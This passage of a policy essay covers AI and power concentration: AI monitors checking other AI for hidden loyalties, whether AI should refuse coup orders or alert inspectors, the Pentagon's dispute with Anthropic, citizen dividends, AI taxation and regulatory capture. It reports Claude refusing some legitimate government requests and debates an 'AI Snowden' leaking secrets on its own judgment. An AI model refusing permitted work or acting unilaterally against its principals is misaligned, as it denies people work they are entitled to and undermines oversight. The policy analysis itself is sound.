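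Legislatures would have to pay for these systems, courts and audit offices would have to learn to use them, and developers would have to offer them the best models. Forethought wants representatives of all major parties to have access to AI for political strategy, so that a ruling party cannot keep it for itself. The press and the public should have access too unless release would be dangerous. Where defenders get early access to hacking tools, several parties should monitor how they use them.

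An AI monitor should come from a different developer than the system it checks, because the same hidden loyalty could otherwise affect both. The law should also give oversight bodies money for AI and a right to the records it needs, such as orders and logs. A parliamentary committee with an excellent model can learn little if the defence ministry refuses to hand these over.

### Character or oversight

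Anthropic's constitution relies partly on Claude's character to prevent an illegitimate seizure of power. If Claude has good values, it should refuse to take part even when nobody is watching. Barak thinks AI should have good character, but considers relying on character to prevent a seizure "doomed to fail".

He thinks Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance improved civil liberties, but he would not want an "AI Snowden" that decides by itself to publish secrets, partly because developers have no democratic mandate to give their products that power. A Lawfare article similarly asks where a company gets the authority to write a "constitution" at all.

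Barak's other reasons are practical. A human official can go home, talk to neighbours and read the news, while a model on a classified network has little information beyond its task and may be unable to recognise a coup. Armies also need systems that behave predictably in war, so he expects strong pressure for models that refuse less often. He proposes that the democratic process decide how government may use AI, and that other people and AI monitors check that the government complies.

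Forethought goes further than Barak would, suggesting that AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. False alarms would be a serious problem. If a government's models handle 10 million requests a day and mistake one in a million for part of a coup, they will raise ten false alarms a day. Sending these to the press would expose secrets, and people would soon ignore the alarms. A law could instead name an inspector with the necessary clearance to receive them. The AI would then be following a public rule about whom to inform, which would avoid much of what Barak dislikes about an AI Snowden.

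Refusal requires less independence than whistleblowing. The soldiers in Seoul who stalled didn't have to leak anything or understand the president's whole plan. Refusal also takes effect as soon as the order is given, whereas a committee may need weeks to act, and a plotter can dismiss or arrest its members. If AI that cannot refuse orders replaces people who might have refused them, the country loses a check that has stopped coups before.

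A leader could still deceive the AI, for example by telling it that terrorists have occupied the parliament. The AI would not need to judge whether the story is true if it refused to act against the parliament, the courts or an election unless a judge and several officials had signed the order electronically. This rule would be as predictable as Barak wants, and an elected legislature could decide which actions require these signatures.

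Barak is right that an AI's character cannot be the main defence, since whoever controls the training can change it. But oversight also fails if a leader ignores it. A short list of requests that the model must refuse, with outside tests to check that it does, would make both safeguards harder to get around. The list should stay short, because a model that also refuses legitimate work gives officials a good reason to demand one that never refuses.

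### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Something like this happened in 2026. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer with models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic refused in February. In March the government declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

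Officials had practical complaints as well. Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Anthropic later resolved these problems, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes. The Pentagon also argued that private companies should not dictate how the military operates.

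Two courts reached different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the narrower law, which applies only where an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic (TechRadar, *'Illegal and baseless'*). Her ruling lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude, but not punish the company by cutting it off from unrelated business (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

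On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson objected that the government could now use the law against any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes, even lawful ones. The National Law Review adds that ordinary commercial features could qualify, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

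Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force in the meantime.

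The Pentagon's democratic argument has some force, since voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. But "lawful" is a weak limit because, as Barak points out, legislators wrote the laws without AI in mind. AI can combine legally available data to identify and track millions of people, which officials could never have done by hand.

The case also weakens one of Forethought's main hopes, contracts between companies and governments. Forethought considered these especially promising because they are fairly easy to put in place and would address much of the risk. It also expected them to be hard to undo, since a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. But a government can switch to another supplier and punish the one that refused, as a warning to others. Having several suppliers makes switching easier, because officials can pick the least restrictive one. Limits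 on surveillance and autonomous weapons will therefore last longer if a law applies them to every supplier.

### When the state is the abuser

Public control over AI companies is most dangerous if a government merges the leading ones into a single national project. Nobody outside would have the expertise to audit it, and no rival's AI could monitor its systems. The army would depend on one supplier, and a few officials could keep the best models for themselves. A single project could reduce racing and protect models from theft, but Forethought would accept one only if other risks made it necessary.

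Officials could also use the fear of a coup as a pretext to gain control of AI. Suppose a law lets the president place a security commissioner in every AI company to look for disloyal executives. The president could appoint allies, let them dismiss engineers who object, and so gain the access to AI that the law was meant to deny plotters.

One safeguard is to split authority. A legislature could appoint inspectors for fixed terms and let the opposition choose some of them. The inspectors could examine AI systems and report their findings, but not run the systems or dismiss anyone. Mehta proposes similar independence for expert groups that assess dangerous models, with company staff stepping aside when a report concerns their own employer. Forethought recommends that legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries oversee a national AI project. It prefers a partnership with private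 companies to nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to the resulting models.

Court review is the other common reply, and the Anthropic case suggests that it can restrain a government but may be too slow. The 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products passed about three weeks before the appeals court ruled. Emergency orders against an AI company could expire after two weeks unless a judge confirms them. This would prevent a doubtful order from achieving its purpose while the case is pending.

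Neither reply works if the executive ignores the other branches. War on the Rocks reports that the Trump administration has openly refused to follow some of Congress's instructions on defence, which leaves Congress with its powers over funding, investigations and impeachment. Splitting authority works better when the executive physically cannot act without someone else's consent. For example, if a court holds one of the electronic keys needed to operate a large robot force at home, a president cannot use the force there simply by ignoring the judge.

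### Signs that a safeguard is failing

A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, as Forethought concedes. But removing them takes time and is often visible, and some people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Outsiders can watch for the following signs.

| Safeguard | Who has to adopt it | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules for models | Developers, and governments as buyers | Unannounced changes, secret exceptions for government versions |
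| Limits on internal use | Developers and regulators | Executives exempt from logging, large unexplained use of compute |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Developers, auditors and legislatures | No access to training data or code, a new auditor after a bad finding |
| Several military suppliers | Defence ministries and legislatures | All suppliers rely on one company's AI, or one supplier's share grows large enough for a coup |
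| Refusal of unlawful orders | Developers, defence ministries and legislatures | Demands for models that never refuse, cuts to independent testing |
| Strong AI for oversight bodies | Legislatures, courts, audit offices and developers | Watchdogs have much older models than the agencies they check, or agencies withhold records |

Many of these signs can be innocent. A ministry may want an AI system to refuse fewer requests because the refusals keep its analysts from doing their work, and a company may replace an auditor who was bad at the job. A legislature should therefore decide in advance who has to explain each sign and how quickly. If the explanation is late, deployment of the system should stop until it arrives. This is especially important during an emergency, when leaders can most easily justify skipping the checks.

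## Protecting incomes and citizens' bargaining power if labour loses value

Even if nobody plots to seize power, workers replaced by AI would lose their wages and, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, the leverage that strikes and taxes gave them over the state. A monthly payment can replace the wages but not the leverage, so planners have to consider how a measure affects both.

### What the employment figures show so far

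By late 2026, some young workers seemed to be losing out to AI, but there was no mass unemployment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. By contrast, Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports that firms using AI intensively increased their headcount by 10 to 12% compared with similar firms that adopted it more slowly, and that the increase included people early in their careers. But two Harvard researchers replied that growing firms may spend more on everything, including AI. Heavy users may also take customers from rivals, which then employ fewer people.

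These figures are a poor guide to what would happen if AI could do most jobs, because few organisations use it that way yet. In one month, 98% of OpenAI's own staff used its coding agent, compared with 17% of its business users and 1% of individual users. Job losses may also come suddenly. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of the job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. Stable employment during an expansion is therefore weak evidence about what will happen in the next downturn.

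The unemployment rate can understate the damage because it counts only people who are looking for work. Suppose 950 of 1,000 workers have jobs and 50 are looking for one, so unemployment is 5%. If 40 lose their jobs and 30 of them give up looking, unemployment rises only to 6.2%. Graduates who never find a first job may not appear in the figures either. Governments should also watch hiring and the share of adults in work. Amodei adds wages, underemployment and labour's share of national income, because people may keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse.

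Forecasts of job losses still differ widely. Goldman Sachs expects that, over ten years, AI will temporarily displace just over 9% of the US workforce. Nearly 200 economists and technology leaders have signed a warning about job displacement, including Acemoglu, who in 2023 did not expect mass joblessness. A sensible plan therefore starts with measures that help even if job losses stay small, and prepares larger measures in case they are needed.

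### Who pays, and when

Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. With unemployment near 5%, it would offer wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts that can hold shares in AI companies. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits. It would add payments similar to a basic income, financed by new taxes, only if unemployment exceeded historical peaks. The thresholds are easy to understand, but unemployment may cross them too late if discouraged workers stop looking for jobs and are no longer counted as unemployed.

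| Instrument | Who pays | When money arrives | How it can fail or be evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Taxpayers or employers | Soon after a worker takes a lower-paid job | No new job to take |
| Citizen's dividend | Depends on the tax or fund behind it | Regularly, once the law and funding exist | Later cuts, inflation, narrower eligibility |
| Public stakes in AI companies | Taxpayers if the state buys, shareholders if companies give | When companies pay dividends or the state sells | Profits move to a company the state doesn't own |
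| Tax on capital | Owners of businesses and wealth | Yearly, or when owners sell | Owners move away or delay selling |
| Tax on compute | Owners of data centres | As soon as chips are in use | Data centres move abroad |
| Tax on AI use | AI providers and their customers | With each sale | Companies run open models on their own chips |
| Windfall clause | AI companies that have signed | Only after extraordinary profits | Profits move to a company that has not signed |

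Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker accepts a lower wage. If someone's pay falls from $80,000 to $50,000 and the insurance covers half the gap, they receive $15,000 a year for a limited time. This encourages people to take a new job quickly, and AI Frontiers calls the evidence promising. But it works only if there are jobs to take, so it suits a difficult transition much better than a permanent collapse in demand for labour.

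*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit, before anyone knows which of them will get rich, to giving away part of any profits that are enormous relative to the world economy. In its illustrative schedule, a company owes 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so a company with $2 trillion in yearly profits would owe about $171 billion. That is around $500 for each American, or $21 for each person in the world. No company earns remotely that much now, so companies could sign at little immediate cost, but the clause would not help workers who lose their jobs before such profits appear.

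Public stakes in AI companies have attracted unusually broad support. In June 2026 President Trump said he was exploring federal stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Saunders's *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* mentions reports that OpenAI offered the government 5% of the company. For every $1 trillion a company is worth, a 5% stake is worth $50 billion, or about $150 per American. A 4% annual return on that stake would give each person about $6 a year.

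A public stake in AI companies is more useful as insurance, because its value rises in the same future in which wages fall. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines four AI scenarios. According to Windfall Trust's summary, it includes public equity purchases among the policies a government would not regret in any of the four. However, a government that owns part of an AI company has a conflict of interest, because it earns less if it regulates that company strictly. A separate fund that holds shares in many companies, with managers whom ministers cannot instruct, would reduce this conflict.

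The AI dividend proposed by the New York politician Alex Bores would fund direct payments, training, education and government capacity to supervise AI, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). The spending on oversight would also protect some of the bargaining power that cash payments alone do not protect.

### Taxing an economy that needs few workers

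Most tax systems rely heavily on wages, so their revenue would fall just as more people needed help. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, start from a standard model of output:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *A* is productivity and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. Workers receive the remaining share, 1 − α. If α is 0.4 and the government takes a quarter of all wages, it collects 15% of output. If AI raises α to 0.9, the same tax collects 2.5%, and even a 100% tax on wages could collect at most 10%.

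Korinek and Lockwood would therefore shift taxation to consumption while humans still account for most of it. A consumption tax at a constant rate also reaches people who live on existing wealth, since they pay when they spend it, and it does little to discourage investment. Many countries could use their existing value-added tax (VAT) for this. But an owner who reinvests profits pays no consumption tax on them until somebody spends them, so wealth that gives its owners a great deal of power could escape this tax for decades.

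In Korinek and Lockwood's more distant scenario, AI systems produce most of the value and use much of it for their own purposes, so a tax on human consumption does not reach what they use. They compare the problem to harvesting a growing stock. If the government takes too much now, less is left to grow, and if it takes too little, people alive today gain nothing. In the simplest version, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If AI-controlled capital grew from $100 trillion to $120 trillion in a year, the tax would take $4.8 trillion and leave $115.2 trillion. If people are less willing to postpone consumption in return for growth, the best rate in the same example rises to about 11%, or roughly $13 trillion.

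The calculation assumes that people can still tax AI systems that pursue their own ends. A government that had lost control of them might not be able to collect anything, so the harvesting tax cannot replace measures against loss of control.

Taxes on AI itself are more controversial. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a surcharge on each use of a model, added at the point of sale. The tax would apply in the country where customers use the AI, even if the data centre is abroad, whereas a tax on compute gives companies a reason to build elsewhere. Irwin and colleagues expect governments to enforce the surcharge through the same systems they could use to monitor compute. But if a company runs an open model on its own chips, there is no sale to tax. Use is also usually measured in tokens (small pieces of text that a model reads or writes), which are a poor measure of value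 because one model may need many more of them than another for the same job.

The main disagreement is over whether to tax businesses' use of AI. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt it for now, because a tax on a hospital's AI scan reader makes treatment more expensive and discourages a useful investment. Congressman Greg Casar wants big corporations to pay a higher rate than individuals. He points out that a company saves payroll taxes when it replaces a worker with AI, and that his tax would bring in money even if AI companies weren't yet making a profit. A tax that exempts businesses raises money with less waste, but taxing them can steer them towards AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Korinek and Lockwood accept that this can work early in the transition, but it becomes ineffective once labour has lost most of its value.

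Wealth taxes raise money from those who gain most, but owners can move away before the tax begins. Fortune (2026) reports estimates, which are uncertain, that more than $1 trillion of billionaires' wealth left California ahead of a ballot measure. Leaving a country is harder than leaving a state, especially for US citizens, whom the federal government taxes wherever they live. National taxes are therefore a better basis for a dividend than state taxes.

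### What a $25,000 dividend would cost

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China slowdown, includes a citizen's dividend financed from the gains of AI. According to *Introducing Plan A*, it starts in 2033 at $25,000 per person per year. Paying that to about 340 million Americans would cost $8.5 trillion a year, or 27% of current US GDP (about $32 trillion). To pay it on top of existing spending without more borrowing, the federal government would have to raise its revenue from about 17% of GDP ($5.5 trillion) to 44%.

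Growth would make the same dividend easier to afford. The table shows how long GDP would have to grow, after inflation, to bring the dividend down to a smaller share of GDP.

| Share of GDP spent on the dividend | GDP needed | Years at 3% growth | Years at 10% | Years at 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | $42.5 trillion | 10 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 10% | $85 trillion | 33 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 5% | $170 trillion | 57 | 18 | 4.1 |

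In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. An increase of that size in today's GDP would lower the dividend's cost to about 20% of GDP, still more than the federal government now collects in total. The dividend would be "very easy to afford", as *Introducing Plan A* describes it, only with the double-digit or triple-digit growth that the plan expects.

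Without such growth, the tax would have to be very high. Santens, an advocate of basic income, estimates in *How to Fund Universal Basic Income by Taxing Consumption* that a 10% VAT would raise $1.76 trillion a year. Raising $8.5 trillion would then require a rate of about 48%, even if nobody spent less or evaded the tax. If prices rose by the full amount of the tax, $25,000 would buy only what about $16,900 buys now. The gross cost overstates the burden, because people who keep high incomes would return the dividend through their taxes, but fewer people would be able to do so as more lost their wages.

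Plan A pays for the dividend by selling permits for compute and robots. The figures Benzinga quotes from the scenario itself differ from those above: $45,000 for each adult in 2032 and $1 million by 2035. For about 270 million adults, the 2032 payment would cost about $12 trillion. The plan assumes a robot permit costs around $200,000 and limits the United States to 80 million robots that year. If 60 million of these were new, their permits alone would raise about the same amount, but companies would pay that price only if they expected each robot to earn more than its permit cost.

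Séb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that they would. He objects that the plan moves too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and able to replace nearly all workers. He also rejects its forecast of 50% growth in 2032. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that he doesn't engage with the detailed case for fast growth. Windfall Trust describes a model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues that supports some of his doubts. According to the model, AI does not yet speed up research enough for progress to sustain itself, although it is getting closer. Even automated AI research might have little effect on the wider economy if it improved only narrow skills.

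The danger is that many people will lose their jobs before the permit revenue arrives. Limiting payments to displaced workers would cost far less during that period. Paying 20 million people $25,000 each would cost $500 billion, or 1.6% of current GDP. Graduates who have never had a job would also need to qualify. The government could start with these payments and extend them to more people as revenue grows.

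### What the cash trials tested

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran the largest recent American trial of regular cash payments. From late 2020, it gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 randomly chosen people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) first reported that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group and were two percentage points less likely to be in work. Excluding the payments, their yearly income was about $1,500 lower than the control group's, a reduction of about 12 cents for each dollar of cash. Recipients mostly used the extra time for leisure, and the quality of their jobs didn't improve.

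Early results from a smaller pilot in Stockton, California, were more encouraging. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* says they suggest that such payments reduce unemployment among people with low incomes and help them pay off debts. But the pilot paid only 125 people $500 a month, and its results are weaker evidence of how payments affect work than those of the OpenResearch trial.

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2018) compared the state with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the dividend. It found no effect on the share of people in work, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason overall employment did not fall is that residents spend the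 money locally, which creates jobs and offsets some people's choice to work less. Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer, who studied what happens after larger and smaller payments, found evidence of both effects and a small net decline in work.

These studies are fairly good evidence against the fear that modest payments make most people stop working. They can't show what would happen if employers needed few workers, because the recipients lived in an economy with plenty of jobs. OpenResearch paid too few people to affect rents or wages, and its recipients knew when the money would stop. Alaska's dividend is permanent and nearly universal, but far too small to live on. If nearly everyone depended on a payment, the more important questions would be whether landlords would raise rents to absorb it, whether the tax base could support it and whether politicians would keep it.

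A better test would pay everyone in a town that had just lost its main employer, and would measure prices, rents and political participation as well as work. It still couldn't reproduce the conditions of a country where labour had lost its value, because residents could move to a town with jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $200 million to research on economic policies, including trials.

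### Whether a government could stop paying

Carvalho thinks elites would have no incentive to support a basic income once they no longer needed workers. He argues that advanced economies built welfare states partly to head off socialist revolutions, when industry still depended on labour. Barak replies in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that voters would force a democratic government to act.

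The example of pensioners offers some support for Barak's argument. Most pensioners no longer work and so cannot strike, yet politicians in rich democracies rarely dare to cut their pensions. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger workers defend pensions that they expect to receive themselves. But pensioners live in a society where most adults still have economic leverage, and many believe they earned their pensions through contributions. If the whole population were without work, votes would be its last strong protection, though they may be enough in a healthy democracy.

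Governments can also reduce a payment without abolishing it. In 2010 Iran replaced energy subsidies with a monthly cash payment worth more than a quarter of a typical household's income. The government left the basic amount unchanged for years, and inflation destroyed most of its value. In 2016 Alaska's governor halved the state's annual dividend to residents to help close a budget gap, even though Alaskans still had the bargaining power that comes from jobs and votes. The state's highest court upheld the cut the following year, and politicians have fought over the dividend in yearly budget negotiations ever since.

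A government can also change who counts as a citizen. Kuwait provides its citizens with state jobs and generous benefits, paid for mostly with oil revenue, but these did not give Kuwaitis enough power to keep their elected parliament. The emir dissolved it in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The government has since revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people.

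Income without taxes does not always lead to autocracy. Michael Ross argues in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil has helped authoritarian governments survive, particularly since about 1980. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found no such general tendency. Norway has vast oil wealth and remains one of the world's strongest democracies, but it was a democracy with high taxes before it found oil, and it still needs workers and taxpayers. Its example suggests building strong institutions before the new wealth arrives, but it is weaker evidence on whether those institutions could survive without any demand for labour.

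### Funds, shares and votes

A constitutional fund makes a dividend harder to cut. Alaska's constitution bars politicians from spending the fund's principal but doesn't guarantee the dividend, so the governor's cut was legal. A stronger rule would also protect the payment, tie it to prices or national income, and define who receives it. Such a fund would have to be very large. At a return of 4%, an annual dividend of $8.5 trillion would require a fund of more than $212 trillion, over six times current US GDP. Norway's fund, the largest of its kind, holds about $2 trillion for 5.6 million people. If it paid out 3% a year, each person would get less than $11,000.

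Individual ownership spreads control more widely. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* places it in an American tradition that includes support for home ownership after the Second World War and tax-favoured retirement accounts. Shares are also harder for a government to take away than payments, because it would have to expropriate millions of owners rather than change a budget. But owners in need may sell. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and a small group came to control much of the economy. The United States avoided this with the companies it set up for Alaska Natives in 1971 by barring shareholders from selling their stock. Shares in AI companies could carry the same restriction, and owners would then live on the dividends.

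Epoch AI compares how much control these arrangements give citizens. A basic income gives the least, because recipients have no say over the businesses that finance it. Individual shares give more, but millions of small shareholders struggle to act together. A democratically run fund that votes as a large shareholder could sometimes give citizens more influence over companies than individual shares would. But it could also give more power to whichever party controls it, so citizens might elect its board separately from the government.

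Epoch AI also considers giving each citizen ownership of valuable equipment with a switch to disable it. Owners could then threaten to halt production if a ruler ignored them, much as workers can by striking. This would be the most direct replacement for lost leverage, but also the least tested. A hacker could trigger the switches, poor owners might sell control of them, and a government could force people to surrender them. A safer version might let a large group of owners jointly shut down part of a company's equipment, with exceptions for hospitals and power supplies.

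Voting reform is a cheaper way to protect the dividend. A constitution could require a referendum before anyone reduces the dividend or narrows eligibility, and an independent body could keep the electoral roll so that a government cannot remove its opponents. In 1999, 83% of Alaskan voters rejected a plan to use some of the state fund's earnings for government spending. The vote was advisory, but no governor cut the dividend for 17 years. A binding vote would protect the dividend better, but it would also make the dividend harder to reduce when the country cannot afford it. In a recession, the rule could allow a temporary cut that ends automatically unless voters extend it.

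Referendums, courts and property rights depend on officials who obey them, so none of these measures would survive a seizure of power. Citizens also have to secure these measures while employers and governments still need their work. A sensible order would be to protect voting rights and start building the fund now, give people non-saleable shares while shares are still affordable, and introduce the full dividend when revenue allows.

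People in other countries would have even less protection. Under Plan A, the US government would pay an average of $1,200 a year to about 4 billion adults outside the United States and China, at a cost of $4.8 trillion a year. These adults could not vote in the country that pays them, and many of their own governments would have no large AI companies to tax. Those governments could seek a treaty that gives them a share in a fund, or seek taxes on AI sold within their borders. They would have more bargaining power while AI companies still need their markets, land and electricity.

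## Passing and keeping rules despite industry influence

A tax on AI, an audit requirement or a citizen's dividend needs a legislature to pass it and later legislatures to keep it. The companies that would bear the cost have money, expertise and a strong reason to take part at every stage. They may correct technical mistakes in a rule or remove the parts that would have protected the public.

### How capture works

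In his classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler concluded that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). As Carvão and colleagues summarise the argument, a few companies with a lot at stake try harder to influence a rule than millions of people who each have little at stake.

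Suppose weakening a safety rule saves five companies $200 million a year in total and costs 340 million residents $2 each, or $680 million in total. Each company gains $40 million, so it can profitably spend millions on lobbying. Hardly any resident would give up an afternoon to save $2. The companies probably win, although the public loses more than three times as much as the companies gain.

Stigler mainly had in mind established firms that want strict rules to keep newcomers out. Companies can also use their influence to get weak rules or none. They have several ways to do it:

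- Control of information: officials rely on companies for facts about their models, and the companies choose what to share.
- Agenda-setting: companies influence which problems seem urgent. If a debate is all about beating China, a proposal for safety audits looks like a distraction.
- Movement of staff: an official may go easy on a future employer, or may come from the industry and share its outlook.
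- Campaign money: donors can reward friendly politicians and threaten hostile ones.

Companies can also fund academics, think tanks and media that officials trust.

### A test for capture

In January 2011 Meredith Attwell Baker, a member of the US telecoms regulator, voted to let the cable company Comcast buy NBC Universal. A few months later she left for a senior job at Comcast. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accept that capture is plausible in such cases but warn that plausibility is far from proof. Such a move is reason to investigate whether the company influenced the regulator's decision.

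Their definition, which The Regulatory Review quotes, requires that regulation be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" towards that of the industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to show three things:

1. What the public interest requires in this case, with reasons.
2. That policy repeatedly moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
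3. That the industry meant to cause this shift and took steps that plausibly did cause it.

This test is hard to meet, mainly because people disagree about what is in the public interest. According to The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Carpenter and Moss concede that probably no case meets it without dispute. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, came closest in the early 1970s.

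Sales of AI chips to China show how the test works. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. The lobbying and the policy shift are both well documented, but an official could sincerely believe that selling these chips keeps China dependent on American suppliers, and the president may have wanted something in return from Beijing. Internal security assessments that officials overruled would be much better evidence of capture than the lobbying.

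Carpenter and Moss complain that people who allege regulatory capture often want to abolish an agency instead of repairing it. If industry influence has made a rule less useful but the public is still better off with it, repealing it would do harm.

### Evidence from interviews and public comments

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, research and civil society. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence through academics in ten and information management in nine. The industry's prestige came up in seven, as did influence through the media. Donations and staff movement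 were less common answers, but the large AI election funds did not exist yet.

Most of the experts worried about rules that are too weak, unlike in Stigler's classic case. Their examples included exempting particular companies and shifting duties from the developers of a model to the businesses that use it. Yet most did not think industry had already captured US AI policy. The interviews show which methods of influence the experts noticed, but they don't measure how much each one changed policy. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would struggle to agree on the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test.

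Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they identify 249 instances of capture mechanisms and call on policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. The most common mechanisms were shaping how people talk and think about AI, and breaking or stretching existing laws. These instances are good evidence that companies are trying to bend policy, but proving capture would also require showing, for each rule, that the companies succeeded and that the public lost.

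US agencies usually have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing the final version. These comments leave a written record that researchers can analyse. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It uses language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and compares comments of equal length.

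Companies do not appear to have overwhelmed regulators with technical evidence. In their comments, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites, while the trade associations that represent them cited more legal and government sources.

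This is fairly good evidence against one form of capture, in which companies bury an agency in documents. It is weak evidence about other forms, because a company that has made its case in private meetings has little need for citations. Citations also do not show whether a comment changed anything. Tran and colleagues mention Love's research on 854 federal rules, which found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

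### AI money in the 2026 midterms

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy. (A super PAC is a political committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not give money to candidates.) Leading the Future wants light national rules, and Public First wants stricter ones. NDTV Profit gives the totals, which for Public First come from the group itself:

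| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 | 10 |
| Success rate | 85% | 59% |

Two of the races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided at the time of this count.

These success rates are poor evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning and the other eight had an even chance, about 43 would win even if the group's money changed no votes. A group that backs candidates in close races will lose more often, even if its money makes more difference.

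HR NEWS (2026) reports The Intercept's analysis of filings up to late October, which found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, less than a third of it in competitive races, and still had $34 million in the bank.

Spending on a candidate who is sure to win can still buy access. Access is most useful to a group that wants to stop legislation, since a bill can fail in either chamber or be vetoed. But the group cannot count on the candidates it backs. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Researchers should measure the group's influence by comparing its winning candidates' votes on AI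 bills in 2027 with those of similar members who received no money.

### Alex Bores and the voter backlash

Leading the Future tried hardest to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator and then ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Scripps News reports that one of its committees spent over $8 million against him. Public First spent more to support him, $13 million to $15 million depending on the count. On 23 June he lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. With 85% of the votes counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores had 35%.

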